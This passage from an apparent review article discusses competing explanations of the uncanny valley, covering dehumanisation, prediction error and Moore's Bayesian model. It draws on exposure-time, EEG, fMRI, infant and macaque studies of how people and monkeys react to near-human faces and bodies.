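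Wang and colleagues mention the simpler possibility that withdrawal feels eerie because it violates an expectation. They see their hypothesis as a more specific version of that idea, which spells out what the viewer expected and how the android failed to meet the expectation. They also consider it compatible with explanations based on mismatched features, such as human eyes in an artificial face. They take the mismatch account to describe which faces cause unease, and the dehumanisation account to describe the mental steps that lead to it.

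If mismatched features already predict which faces people find eerie, the dehumanisation hypothesis has to predict something further. For example, it could predict that, of two equally mismatched faces, people will find the one they first took for a person eerier. No published experiment has made this comparison.

Mori's prosthetic hand fits the sequence of events better than any of the photographs, since the person who shakes it believes at first that it is real. But it has no face, and few people would say that a hand has a mind. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may also use hands to judge whether a mind is present, and propose measuring how a hand's animacy changes over time. They cite Poliakoff and others, who found that prosthetic hands are eerier than either human or mechanical ones, although the more lifelike prosthetic hands are less eerie. If a hand were eerie without anyone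 attributing a mind to its owner and then withdrawing it, the face experiments would explain only part of what Mori described.

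## How quickly the unease begins

Wang and colleagues expected viewers to attribute a mind to an android's face at first, then start withdrawing that attribution about 400 milliseconds after the face appears. If this withdrawal causes the unease, people who only glimpse the face should feel little of it. Wang's experiments did not test this prediction, but researchers in Singapore, York and Essex have since published relevant evidence.

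### A glimpse of 50 milliseconds

At Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Jodie Yam (not the Yam of the hotel experiment) and colleagues showed people faces for either 50 milliseconds or three seconds. They started with 182 pictures, an enlarged version of Mathur and Reichling's set that also includes real people. They ranked the pictures by human-likeness and kept every other one, leaving 63 robots and 28 humans.

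Forty-one people aged 21 to 31 took part, 20 in the brief group and 21 in the long one. Each person saw every face once, in random order, which avoided the repetition that weakened Wang's experiment. A copy of the face with its pixels scrambled immediately replaced it for one second. The viewers then rated the face from 1 to 7 on three scales: unattractive to attractive, reassuring to eerie, and artificial to natural. The researchers excluded one viewer who had given the same answer to most questions.

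People rated the glimpsed faces about as eerie as the faces they saw for three seconds (4.70 against 4.59), and the difference was too small to be reliable (p = 0.30). Ratings of naturalness also hardly differed (3.27 against 3.21). Only attractiveness changed reliably, rising from 2.84 to 2.99 with the longer look. As the faces became more human-like, eeriness rose and then fell along much the same curve in both groups.

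The two curves were bound to be parallel, because the equation that the researchers fitted allows exposure time to move the whole curve up or down but not to change its shape. The equation therefore can't test the dehumanisation account's narrower prediction, that a brief look should make androids less eerie without affecting ratings of people and mechanical robots. The spread of the eeriness ratings provides some indirect evidence against this prediction. If a glimpse made the eeriest faces less eerie, it should have narrowed the spread, but the spread was slightly wider in the brief group (a standard deviation of 1.20, compared with 1.11). However, the researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a large effect, and a study with 20 people in each group could easily miss a modest one.

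The curve also has only one bend, while Mori's has two. Yam and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest they may have lost the second bend by using only half of the faces. They put the eeriest faces at about −50 on the scale from mechanical to human in one part of the paper and at about −25 in another. As Yamaguchi pointed out about the same pictures, people who rate robots alongside real humans keep the upper half of the scale for the humans, so a robot at −25 may look fairly human, even though both figures sound too mechanical for an android.

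#### Sorting the faces

In a second experiment, 33 people sorted the same 91 faces into humans and robots, first after 50 milliseconds and then, following a five-minute break, after three seconds. They were right 85% of the time after the brief look and 90% after the longer one. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone did the brief version first.

People found it hardest to sort faces at about +50 to +60 on the scale, well above the eeriest ones. This fits poorly with the dehumanisation account. If unease comes from mistaking an android for a person and then realising the mistake, the eeriest faces should be those that people mistake for human at a glance. But people mostly recognised the eeriest faces as robots even after seeing them for 50 milliseconds. The experiment can't rule out that people first saw these faces as human and then changed their minds, because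 they pressed the key about half a second after the face had disappeared.

NTU Singapore's own summary, *Taking robots at face value*, gives a total of 111 participants, but the finding about eeriness is based on 40. The total includes people who only sorted faces, 37 of them in a preliminary run.

### Exposure time and processing time

The brain spends much longer than 50 milliseconds processing a picture shown for 50 milliseconds, because signals take time to pass from one area to the next. When a primate sees a face, cells in the first visual area of the cortex begin to fire within 30 to 40 milliseconds, according to *A Neuroscience Levels of Explanation Approach to the Mind and the Brain*. The activity passes through several further areas at intervals of about 15 milliseconds and reaches face-selective cells at about 90 to 100 milliseconds. Yam's faces had therefore vanished before their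 signals reached these cells, and viewers formed their judgments afterward.

The brain can also keep extracting detail from the trace a picture leaves behind unless something interrupts it, so Yam and colleagues followed every face with a scrambled picture. This technique, called backward masking, limits the later stages of processing but leaves the earliest ones largely intact. Recordings from single cells in the first visual area show that masking spares the response before about 100 milliseconds but impairs the later response, according to *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking*. The later response seems to depend on signals that return from higher areas to lower ones.

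Scalp recordings are consistent with this. In two experiments reported in *Object Substitution Masking in Schizophrenia*, masking had no effect on activity up to about 110 or 120 milliseconds but reduced the activity that followed. In one of them, only the later activity was related to how accurately people performed. *Rapid Amygdala Responses during Trace Fear Conditioning without Awareness* reports that masked pictures still produced face-specific responses in early visual areas at about 100 milliseconds. There was no such difference in the fusiform gyrus at about 170 milliseconds, which the researchers think may be partly due to masking. Looser and colleagues had found that responses in the fusiform gyrus distinguish living faces from lifeless ones.

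Masking does not cleanly stop the processing of the first picture, however. *A dynamic spatiotemporal normalization model captures perceptual and neural effects* explains that masking weakens as the gap between the two pictures grows, so a scrambled picture that arrives after three seconds has very little effect. Researchers also disagree about how masking works. *Beyond core object recognition* lists three accounts: the masking picture may overtake the first one through a faster pathway, disrupt the returning signals, or set off inhibition between neighbouring cells. The fastest eye movements towards a target escape masking altogether, according to *The Fastest Saccadic Responses Escape Visual Masking*.

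People can also keep thinking about a picture after it disappears, and the length of Yam's sessions shows how much time they had to do so. Sessions averaged 10.7 minutes in the brief group and 15.3 minutes in the long group, or about seven and ten seconds per face. After subtracting the time for the face, the scrambled picture and the pause between trials, viewers in both groups spent about four and a half seconds on the three questions.

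#### What this means for exposure-time studies

Exposure time therefore determines how much evidence viewers get, but not when they reach a judgment. This affects how to interpret the fall in androids' animacy ratings that Wang and colleagues found between exposures of 100 and 500 milliseconds. The rating scale followed the face with no masking picture and no time limit, so a student who saw an android for 100 milliseconds was still processing it at 400 milliseconds, and continued until they chose a rating.

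If the correction needed only time, these students would have made it before they answered, and their ratings at 100 milliseconds would have been as low as the others. So the longer look must have supplied something else, such as more detail, unless ratings fell because the students saw the faces repeatedly. Either way, the fall does not show when the correction happens. Balas and Auen did mask their images of dolls and people with visual noise, so their shortest exposure of 160 milliseconds is a firmer limit on what viewers could take in.

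For the same reason, Yam's result shows only that people need not keep looking at an android to be disturbed by it. They could still take the android for a person, realize their mistake half a second later, when the screen already shows scrambled pixels, and feel uneasy then. Yam and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a brief exposure does not prevent later stages of processing.

### When the brain tells androids from people

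Brain recordings avoid some of this difficulty because they measure the response as it unfolds. Fitzpatrick, Byrne and colleagues recorded event-related potentials in two experiments at the University of York (*Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks*, 2025). In the first experiment, 29 people saw 30 human faces, 30 androids and 30 mechanical robots for 500 milliseconds each and pressed a button to say whether each was human or a robot.

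In the other experiment, 30 new participants saw 296 photographs for 250 milliseconds each. Half showed ordinary faces, and the rest showed people wearing either an obvious Halloween mask or a silicone mask realistic enough to pass for skin. Participants mistook silicone masks for real faces more often than they did androids. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.29 for silicone masks and 2.27 for androids, compared with about 4 for both mechanical robots and Halloween masks.

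The researchers first analysed the recordings in the conventional way. They averaged the signal from four electrodes at the back right of the head, where faces usually produce a strong response, and compared the types of picture at each moment. They found no convincing difference at any point between people and androids, or between people and silicone masks.

The researchers then used decoding, which looks at the whole pattern of voltages across the scalp. It can detect changes that an average of four electrodes misses, such as when one voltage rises and another falls by the same amount. For each viewer and each moment, the researchers trained a computer program to tell apart the patterns that followed human faces and androids, then tested it on recordings it had not been trained on. If the patterns do not differ, the program can only guess and will be right about half the time. If it does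 reliably better, the brain must have responded differently to the two kinds of picture at that moment. Decoding does not show what the difference consists of or whether the viewer was aware of it.

| Compared with human faces | Conventional analysis | Best decoding accuracy | When decoding worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical robots | Slight difference at 300–400 ms | 72% | About 100 to 800 ms |
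| Androids | No convincing difference | 62% | Around 100 ms, then 500–700 ms |
| Halloween masks | Clear difference at 170–230 ms | 97% | From about 100 ms onwards |
| Silicone masks | No convincing difference | 76% | Peaks at 100–200 ms and around 600 ms |

Plainly artificial faces produced a lasting difference, while near-human faces produced an early peak and a late one. Fitzpatrick and colleagues attribute the early difference to simple properties of the images, such as contrast and edges, because they think expectations and beliefs have little influence on the brain's response so soon. They suggest that the late difference reflects higher-level judgements, such as whether a face is authentic, and may correspond to the feeling of unease.

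#### The early difference

The early response may reflect more than contrast and edges, although a difference in texture could produce it, as with dolls. *Parallel processing of distinct facial signals for the rapid evaluation* reports that the same kind of analysis can distinguish negative faces from positive ones starting at about 82 milliseconds, so some evaluation of a face may already be under way by then. The evidence is weak, since the best accuracy was only 51.5%, and negative and positive faces also differ in the shape of their features.

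Either way, the early difference is evidence against a strict version of the dehumanisation account, in which the brain processes an android exactly like a person until about 400 milliseconds. A looser version could be right only if the brain registers the difference early without yet using it to judge whether the face is alive. This is possible, but earlier recordings with dolls conflict on the point.

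#### The late difference

The late window is harder to interpret than Fitzpatrick and colleagues allow. Viewers took about 800 milliseconds to classify a human or an android, so between 500 and 700 milliseconds they were getting ready to press one button for a human or another for a robot. The program may have detected them preparing to move. In the experiment with masks, the researchers varied which button meant "face" between people, but this doesn't help because each person kept the same buttons throughout and the program learned from each person separately.

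The late peak is unlikely to be the brain's response to the picture disappearing. It came at around 600 milliseconds in both experiments, although the faces stayed on screen for 500 milliseconds in one and 250 in the other.

The researchers predict that brain activity in the late window should correlate with ratings of uncanniness, but they leave the test to future work. A separate group of 20 people rated the silicone masks only slightly more uncanny than the Halloween masks (4.5 against 4.3 out of 7, with real faces at 2.7). The Halloween masks didn't produce anything like the pattern of two separate peaks, so that pattern seems to depend on how closely a face resembles a human one rather than on how uncanny it looks. The study shows that the brain distinguishes near-human faces from real ones both early and late, but not which of these stages matters for the feeling of unease.

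### Fifty robots along the valley

Comparing three kinds of face can't show whether a brain response follows Mori's curve. In *Electrophysiological Correlates of the Uncanny Valley*, Yamaguchi, Bautista and Daly (2026) recorded the brain responses of 32 people at the University of Essex to 50 robot faces, ranging from plainly mechanical to almost human. Each face appeared nine times, for five seconds each time. In a third of the blocks, participants only looked at the faces. In the others, they rated either how human the robot was or how pleasant or creepy it would be to deal with.

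The researchers averaged the response to each face across viewers and plotted it against the face's human-likeness. They then tested how many bends the best-fitting curve needed. A valley needs at least two bends, one where liking starts to fall and one where it starts to recover. Pleasantness ratings had this shape, starting to fall at about −50 on the human-likeness scale and to recover at about +30. The table shows which brain measures did too.

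| Measure | Time after the face appears | Shape across the 50 robots |
|---|---|---|
| N170 | 150–200 ms | Weakens as faces become more human, then levels off |
| N400 | 350–550 ms | Valley, much like the ratings |
| Late positivity | 600–1,000 ms | Single peak near the middle of the scale |
| Frontal theta rhythm | From before the face to 1,000 ms | Single peak near the middle of the scale |
| Frontal alpha asymmetry | From before the face to 1,000 ms | No reliable pattern |

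The N400 is a negative wave at around 400 milliseconds that is larger when people see something unexpected. Earlier studies had found a larger N400 for a moving android, but the faces in this study were still. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the uncanny valley arises mainly because a face violates expectations about human faces. They think the late positivity and theta rhythm reflect the extra effort of dealing with a face that is hard to classify.

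They had also expected to see signs of emotion in the alpha rhythm, whose balance between the left and right sides of the forehead tends to shift with positive and negative feelings. They found none, and suggested that the emotional side of the uncanny valley may be weaker than people assume. They add that not finding an effect does not show that there is none, and the reaction-time experiments at Essex offer some evidence against their suggestion.

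The N400 result is the closest match yet between a brain response and the uncanny valley curve. It appeared at all four electrodes that the researchers examined along the midline of the head (p between 0.002 and 0.011), but those electrodes sit close together and pick up much of the same signal. Adding a second bend to the fitted curve also helped much less for the N400 than for the ratings, accounting for 14% to 18% of the remaining variation, against 47%. And two curves with similar shapes are weaker evidence than finding that the same faces that received low ratings also produced large N400s.

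Its timing fits the dehumanisation account, since the window from 350 to 550 milliseconds includes the moment when viewers are supposed to start withdrawing the mind they attributed to a face. But a face can violate viewers' expectations without their having attributed a mind to it. Participants are also unlikely to have mistaken the faces for real people, because all 50 were robots, the participants knew this, and they saw each one nine times. The valley appeared anyway, so if viewers did withdraw something, it was an impression they already knew to be false.

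The N170 results do not settle whether earlier stages matter. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the many uncontrolled differences between the pictures could have hidden an early effect. Schindler, Zell and colleagues controlled their pictures better in *Differential effects of face-realism and emotion on event-related brain potentials* (2017) by drawing the same characters at six levels of realism. They found that the N170 was strongest for the most abstract and the most realistic faces and weaker in between. The Essex recordings show the initial decline but no recovery.

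### Measuring the reaction without asking about it

People have time to reflect when they give ratings, and being asked for a rating may prompt them to look for something creepy. Yamaguchi's two earlier experiments with the same 50 robots avoided both problems.

One experiment used affective priming. A robot's face appeared for 150 milliseconds, followed by a word such as "peace" or "murder" for 200 milliseconds. The 61 participants pressed one key for positive words and another for negative ones, as fast as they could. If a face puts people in a negative frame of mind, they should be slower to recognise positive words and quicker to recognise negative ones. For each robot, Yamaguchi subtracted the response time for positive words from the time for negative words, and did the same with errors. Both scores rose with human-likeness up to about −60 on the human-likeness scale, fell to a low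 point between 20 and 40, and rose again.

Participants pressed the key on average a little over 600 milliseconds after the word appeared, or about 770 milliseconds after the face did, so their reaction to the face must have begun early enough to affect that keypress. This limit is much tighter than the several seconds Yam's viewers spent on their ratings, but it does not rule out a correction at 400 milliseconds.

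The other experiment used a version of the implicit association test. The 54 participants saw words and robot faces in random order, sorting the words as before and pressing a single key for every robot. The robots shared a key with the positive words in some blocks and with the negative words in others. People should find it harder to press the "positive" key for a robot they dislike. The errors again formed a valley, with its lowest point near the middle of the scale, but the reaction times showed no pattern.

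Yamaguchi suggests that participants may have traded accuracy for speed, and considers priming the more dependable measure. The error scores also call for caution because they rest on few mistakes. People made errors on only about 2% of trials, and each person saw each robot four times under each arrangement of the keys, so a robot's score compares two groups of four or five mistakes from all 54 people combined. The priming times, which don't have this weakness, show that robots in the valley provoke a negative reaction in people who aren't evaluating them, though neither task can distinguish eeriness from ordinary dislike.

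### Early perception, later correction or both

The unease appears to begin early. People can find a face eerie after a masked glimpse of 50 milliseconds, and the brain distinguishes androids from humans within about 100 to 200 milliseconds. These findings contradict the version of the dehumanisation account in which unease builds as people keep looking.

No one has shown that the unease arises during early perception. The only brain response known to match the uncanny valley pattern comes between 350 and 550 milliseconds, and the other late differences come later still. So early perception probably provides information that a later stage turns into unease. In that later stage, viewers could stop attributing a mind to the robot, but a failed expectation would fit the recordings just as well and would not require anyone to have mistaken the robot for a person.

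One experiment could separate these possibilities by showing every face for 50 milliseconds and varying the time available to process it. A masking picture would follow immediately, after a short delay, or not at all, to interfere with the early stages of processing to different degrees. Masking does little after a few hundred milliseconds, so to control the later stages, viewers would have to answer as soon as they heard a tone. The tone would sound between 300 milliseconds and 1.5 seconds after the face. Half the viewers would judge whether the face looked alive and the other half whether it was eerie, and nobody would see the same face twice.

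If the researchers also recorded brain activity, they would need trials with the masking picture alone, because the mask itself produces a strong response. In *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, 99% of the recording sites in one implanted array responded to the mask.

If early perception causes the unease, people should find androids eerie at the earliest tone at which they answer better than chance, whatever happens to the androids' apparent animacy afterwards. If withdrawal causes it, androids should look alive at the early tones and lifeless at the later ones, and eeriness should rise only as animacy falls.

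## Unease as a failed prediction

A failed expectation could explain why people find a face creepy even when they know it belongs to a robot. The most developed version of this idea comes from predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by continually comparing what it expects with what the senses deliver.

The theory describes a loop. The brain keeps a model of what is out there and uses it to predict the next input. It compares the prediction with the signals that arrive, and the difference is the prediction error. If the error is small, the model stays as it is. If the error is large, the brain revises the model until its predictions fit better. A simple rule for the revision is:

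new estimate = old estimate + weight × (input − prediction)

The weight is high when the input is reliable and low when it isn't, so a shape in fog changes the estimate less than the same shape in daylight. Brain activity should be stronger for things the current model predicts badly.

People learn from experience that things with human skin and hair move like humans, so they expect an android to do the same. Its mechanical movement violates that prediction. A robot with bare metal arms can move in exactly the same way without causing a prediction error, because people expect machines to move mechanically.

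### The same robot with and without its skin

In *The thing that should not be*, Saygin, Chaminade and colleagues (2012) tested this with Repliee Q2, an android with a face moulded from a living woman's. It can move its head and upper body in 42 independent ways, but it can't match human movement exactly. They filmed it performing eight actions, such as drinking from a cup, wiping a table and bowing. Then they stripped off as much of its surface as they could, exposing wires and metal arms, and filmed the same programmed movements again. They couldn't remove the silicone on the face and hands, so they covered it. Finally, they filmed the woman performing each action in her own way after watching the robot do it.

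The android and the stripped robot therefore moved identically, and the android and the woman looked alike. Only the android's appearance and movement disagreed.

Nineteen adults watched two-second clips in a brain scanner, and half of the clips repeated the one before. Brain regions usually respond less to something they have just processed, an effect called repetition suppression, and the researchers measured how much the response dropped for each agent. They preferred this to comparing overall responses, which also depend on contrast, lighting and how much a clip excites the viewer. The table shows the drop, as a percentage change in the signal, in the four places where it differed reliably between agents.

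| Region | Robot | Android | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left anterior intraparietal sulcus | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Right anterior intraparietal sulcus | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Left upper parietal region | 0.23 | 1.06 | 0.55 |
| Left extrastriate body area | 0.51 | 1.20 | 1.08 |

The extrastriate body area, which responds strongly to pictures of bodies, responded to the android much as it did to the woman, so it seems to be sensitive to human form. In the anterior intraparietal sulcus, towards the top of the brain on both sides, the response to the android differed from the responses to both other agents (p = 0.002 for the difference between agents on each side). This region connects the visual areas that process other people's actions with the areas that plan one's own, and Saygin and colleagues think it is well placed to generate predictions about movement.

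A bigger drop in the response is thought to reflect a worse first prediction. A new clip of the android would surprise the brain and cause a strong response, while an immediate repeat would be easy to predict and cause a weak one. In support of this, the researchers found that responses to new clips were stronger for the android than for the other two agents.

#### Limits of the imaging study

Before the scan, each participant watched every clip once and learned which agents were robots, so an error during the scan could not have come from discovering that the android was not a person. The remaining error was more local, between how the android looked and how it moved, and it apparently persisted even though viewers knew the android was a robot.

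The parietal response also appeared despite a lot of practice. Participants saw 864 clips, about 288 of them of the android, in blocks of 12 with the same agent. A brain that learns from its errors should have learned after a few minutes how the android moves. Perhaps an expectation built up over decades is too strong for one session to change, or the parietal response may have a different cause, such as the android being more interesting to look at. Participants answered questions about the clips equally well for all three agents and moved their eyes in the same way, so large differences in attention are unlikely, but small ones are possible. The published averages can't show whether the response shrank during the session.

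The experiment would have been stronger with a fourth kind of clip, showing an agent that looked mechanical but moved like a person. If the parietal response tracks mismatch in general, it should be large for that combination too. If it is large only for things that look human, the prediction error depends on expectations about humans in particular. Saygin and colleagues raise this question but leave it open.

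Blood flow changes too slowly for the scanner to show whether the parietal response came before or after any feeling of unease. Participants also didn't rate how eerie the clips were. Saygin and colleagues say that their data can't establish that prediction error causes the uncanny valley, and describe their contribution to explaining it as modest.

Another difficulty is that the theory can accommodate very different results. In the same experiment, the visual areas at the back of the brain responded most strongly to the stripped robot, and Saygin and colleagues attributed this to its higher contrast and finer detail. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* notes that these areas respond more to robots than to people in study after study, and interprets this as a prediction error caused by the robots' imperfectly human features. If a stronger response to the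 android and a stronger response to the stripped robot can both count as prediction error, brain activity can't confirm the theory unless researchers specify in advance what the viewer expects and where in the brain the error should appear.

### The electrical response to a broken expectation

Urgen and colleagues (2018), in *Uncanny valley as a window into predictive processing in the social brain*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people looked at still images and videos of a woman, a mechanical robot and a realistic robot. They had reasoned in advance that viewers would use an agent's appearance to predict how it would move, and that only the realistic robot would violate this prediction. They therefore expected only that robot to evoke an N400, the wave at around 400 milliseconds that is larger for unexpected things, and the recordings confirmed this.

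This result provides timing information that the scanner could not. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, other researchers have found that unnatural body movements enlarge the N400 by themselves. Such movements do not seem to explain the android's effect, because the mechanical robot also moved mechanically and did not evoke the larger wave.

The experiment still compared only three agents, and one of them could have been unusual for some unrelated reason. An earlier recording study by the same group, with the same types of agent, found no distinctive response to the android. The mu rhythm, which some researchers link to simulating other people's actions, did not differ between agents, and the theta rhythm was stronger for the mechanical robot than for the other two. In *Scoping review of the neural evidence on the uncanny valley*, Vaitonytė, Alimardani and Louwerse searched for studies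 that compared how the brain processes human and artificial agents, and only 13 of the 74 they found qualified.

The 50 still faces in Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) are a better test of generality, and the N400 followed the valley there too. Still faces can't move wrongly, so any prediction they broke was about how the rest of a human-looking face should look. Including such predictions makes the theory broader, but also brings it closer to the view that mismatched features cause the unease, whether or not the brain is predicting anything.

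### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how an android could produce a large error when a robot and a person do not. Suppose that a viewer who sees something starts with even odds that it is human. The brain processes the coarse shape first and the fine detail afterwards. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

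An android's coarse shape favours "human" by 9 to 1, so the viewer's belief that it is human rises from 0.50 to 0.90. Then fine detail, such as skin texture, favours "not human" by 30 to 1. The odds that it is human become 9 to 30, and the belief falls to 0.23.

With a mechanical robot, the coarse shape favours "not human" by 9 to 1 and the detail by another 30 to 1. With a real face, both favour "human" by the same amounts. The detail is equally strong evidence in all three cases, but it does not always agree with the first impression.

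One way to measure the last revision is by the information gained, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the belief changes from p to q, it is:

information = q × log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The unit is the bit, the amount a person gains by learning how a fair coin landed.

| Face | Belief after coarse shape | Belief after fine detail | Information gained in the last step |
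|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.8 bits |
| Mechanical robot | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.13 bits |
| Real face | 0.90 | 0.996 | 0.13 bits |

The android's last revision is about 14 times as large as either of the others. A nearly perfect android would cause a much smaller one. If its details counted against it by only 3 to 1, the belief would fall from 0.90 to 0.75, a gain of 0.13 bits, the same as for a real face. So the example reproduces both sides of the valley.

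This explanation works only if the viewer takes in shape before detail. If the viewer took in both together, the belief about the android would go straight from 0.50 to 0.23, a gain of 0.2 bits, while the beliefs about the robot and the real face would each change by almost 1 bit. The android would be the least surprising of the three. An explanation based on revising a belief therefore needs a first impression, however brief. Yam's 50-millisecond glimpses don't rule out a first impression, since the brain keeps processing a picture after it disappears.

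Prior knowledge has an equally large effect. Suppose a viewer who has learned that the thing is a robot starts with a 1% belief that it is human. The coarse shape raises that belief to 8%, and the detail then lowers it to 0.3%, an information gain of about 0.1 bits. On these numbers, Saygin's well-informed participants should hardly have reacted to the android. They still showed a parietal response, so it can't have come from revising a belief about what the android was. Either perception makes its own predictions regardless of what the viewer has been told, or the response isn't a prediction error.

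### Moore's model of conflicting cues

Moore published a formal model in 2012 that also uses Bayesian reasoning but does not need a sequence of events. *A Bayesian Model of the Uncanny Valley Effect*, which uses Moore's model to explain the effects of therapeutic robots in autism, describes it as an extension of Feldman's model of the perceptual magnet effect. This effect is best known from speech. Listeners hear a slightly odd vowel as closer to a typical one than it is, so differences near a category's centre seem smaller and differences near the boundary between two categories seem larger. Feldman explained the effect as a sensible way of guessing from a noisy signal. A listener who knows which vowel the speaker probably meant can improve their estimate of the sound by shifting it towards that vowel's usual sound.

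Moore added the case of things with several cues, which perception can shift by different amounts. Suppose skin and eyes each have a place on a scale from 0 (doll) to 100 (human), and perception moves each cue 30% of the way towards the category it seems to belong to. (These figures are also invented, and simplify the model.) If a figure's skin and eyes are both at 60, but the skin passes for human and the eyes look like a doll's, the viewer perceives the skin at 72 and the eyes at 42, a gap of 30 points between two cues that match physically. If both cues are at 95, they both pass for human and shift to 96.5, so there is no gap.

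Moore called such disagreement perceptual tension, and expected it to arise at the boundary between categories. *Familiar faces rendered strange* sets out how the model turns it into a curve like Mori's:

affinity = familiarity − sensitivity × tension

Familiarity here means how often things of this sort occur, and sensitivity means how much a given viewer minds the tension. Affinity is high for common things with consistent cues and can fall below zero for rare things with conflicting cues.

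In the worked example, the android causes unease once, when the detail overturns the first impression, and a viewer who has decided whether it is human should feel nothing further. In Moore's model, the cues conflict for as long as the viewer looks, whatever order they came in. Moore's model better fits Jentsch's claim that wax figures could remain unpleasant to people who had already decided they were lifeless. It is also a better fit for viewers who know that an android is a robot, since knowing this doesn't remove the mismatch between its skin and eyes.

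However, people have not responded to blended faces near the boundary as the model would lead us to expect. *Persistence of the uncanny valley* contrasts Moore's proposal with two studies, including Looser and Wheatley's, in which people responded positively to ambiguous blends near the human end. The model could still account for these results if the participants had low sensitivity to tension, or if familiarity rose fast enough to hide it. But unless researchers estimate sensitivity from something other than the ratings it is meant to explain, the model can fit a deep valley, a shallow one or none.

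### Where the expectations come from

If the unease depends on expectations that people learn by looking at faces, very young babies shouldn't show it. *The development of the uncanny valley in infants* (Lewkowicz and Ghazanfar, 2012) measured how long babies looked at real and synthetic faces. Broadbent and colleagues report that infants don't show the effect until they are 12 months old, and that it seems to require early experience with real faces.

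*Familiar faces rendered strange* similarly attributes the eeriness adults see in inconsistent figures to perceptual narrowing, the process by which people become more expert at the kinds of faces they see most. An expert notices small errors that a novice misses. But a baby's eyesight, attention and memory also improve during the first year, so the age at which the effect appears does not show that learning about faces causes it.

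In its report on the infant study, the British Psychological Society objected that a baby who looks at a face for more or less time does not necessarily feel anything like an adult's unease. It also pointed out that the researchers had given the synthetic faces abnormal features, which made them look unreal. Adults may react differently to a face with enlarged eyes than to an almost perfect replica.

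Looking times are also hard to interpret as evidence for prediction error. Developmental psychologists usually take longer looking as a sign that a baby is surprised, while uncanny valley researchers tend to take shorter looking as a sign of aversion. An android should cause both reactions, which would push looking times in opposite directions.

#### Macaques

Experiments with monkeys can test whether viewers need any idea of what separates humans from machines to experience the uncanny valley. Monkeys presumably have no such idea, but they know what other monkeys look like. In *Monkey visual behavior falls into the uncanny valley* (2009), Steckenfinger and Ghazanfar showed five long-tailed macaques real monkey faces and two kinds of synthetic ones. The monkeys looked least often at the realistic synthetic face. According to Broadbent and colleagues, the researchers interpreted this to mean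 that the monkeys recognised the face as one of their own species, and that it then failed to meet their expectations.

Differences between the pictures could also explain the result. The unrealistic face was grey with red pupils, while the realistic one was in colour. *Monkey visual attention does not fall into the uncanny valley* (Carp, Santistevan and colleagues, 2022) describes the criticism that the monkeys may have stared at the grey face because it was novel. The realistic face could then seem less attractive only by comparison.

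Carp and colleagues ran their own version with 11 rhesus monkeys and five levels of realism, giving every face hair and natural colours. Realism had no significant effect on how often the monkeys looked at the screen (p = 0.76) or how long each look lasted (p = 0.08). A more detailed analysis found traces of a valley with neutral faces, where the monkeys looked less often at the eyes of the most realistic artificial face than at those of the real face or the next most realistic one. The pattern did not appear with the three other expressions, and the researchers concluded that support for the effect was minimal.

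Other results are mixed. *Macaque Gaze Responses to the Primatar* describes the 2009 evidence as limited. Carp and colleagues report that a similar study, with long-tailed and rhesus macaques, found no difference in looking time between real, realistic and unrealistic faces. *A Naturalistic Dynamic Monkey Head Avatar Elicits Species-Typical Reactions* found that a degraded avatar, but not a very natural one, put monkeys off.

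The most recent test concerns bodies instead of faces. Martini, Bognár and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic monkey body animation reveals an uncanny valley in macaque body perception*, animated a furry virtual macaque with movements tracked from video of real animals. Eight macaques looked at the best animations the same way they looked at matching real videos. When the researchers gradually made the avatar less realistic, they found an uncanny valley.

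If these dips are real, a viewer can have the reaction without a concept of machines. This counts against theories that depend on ideas about human uniqueness, and fits an account based on expectations that any social animal could learn. But monkeys would also show dips if they inherited a wariness of sick-looking members of their own species, so the macaque results don't establish that the expectations are learned.

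### Why some errors are eerie and others delightful

Jokes, magic tricks and many presents please people because they violate predictions. The size of the prediction error alone therefore doesn't explain why an android is eerie, since an equally large error can be pleasant.

Saygin and colleagues mention street performers who paint themselves gold and move like robots, to suggest that people have firm ideas about how robots move. The example is uncomfortably close to their android, because the performers also combine a human body with mechanical movement. This mismatch is supposed to disturb people, but passers-by give the performers money, which suggests that it can also entertain.

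Defenders of the account could reply that the audience of a joke or a street performance quickly finds an interpretation that fits everything (a man is pretending), whereas no familiar category covers a thing with a woman's face and a machine's movements, so the error keeps returning. This would explain why some wax figures go on bothering people. If the reply is right, unease should also fade once somebody has a good model of androids. Urgen expects something similar, according to the British Psychological Society, because the brain relies on prior knowledge and the usual expectations may weaken as people learn that lifelike robots don't move like living things.

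Another reply is that errors about people matter more than errors about objects, because a stranger who looks or behaves wrongly may be dangerous. *Familiar faces rendered strange* proposes that an unfamiliar, fake appearance causes cold, eerie feelings that motivate people to avoid threats. This is plausible, but it would mean that the unpleasantness comes from a judgement about threat, and that the prediction error only draws attention to the figure.

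Saygin and colleagues warn that a prediction error is not the same as consciously feeling surprised, let alone uneasy. Yamaguchi and colleagues, who found the N400 but no sign of emotion in the alpha rhythm, suggest that near-human faces may surprise viewers without causing immediate negative emotion. This fits an account in which prediction error and unease are separate steps, though no experiment has yet shown what turns one into the other.

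### How it differs from withdrawing a mind

The dehumanisation account is a special case of failed prediction, as Wang and colleagues accept. So evidence that people attribute a mind to a face and then stop doing so would also be evidence for prediction error, and the two accounts agree about the standard case, in which someone briefly mistakes an android for a human.

The dehumanisation and prediction-error accounts differ in two ways. Dehumanisation requires the failed prediction to concern life or mind, while prediction error can concern anything, including how an arm swings. Dehumanisation also attributes the unease to a loss of apparent life, whereas information can be gained when a figure comes to seem either more or less alive. If someone takes a motionless person for a waxwork and then notices breathing, the belief that the figure is human might rise from 0.10 to 0.77, again a gain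 of 1.8 bits. The table shows what each account predicts if the size of the effect alone determines the unease.

| What the viewer meets | Withdrawal of a mind | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| An android that passes for a person at first | Unease | Unease |
| A moving android that the viewer knows is a robot | Little or none, unless the impression of a mind returns | Unease, if its looks still lead the viewer to expect human movement |
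| A "waxwork" that turns out to be a living person | None | Unease |
| A plainly mechanical robot that moves like a person | None | Some unease |
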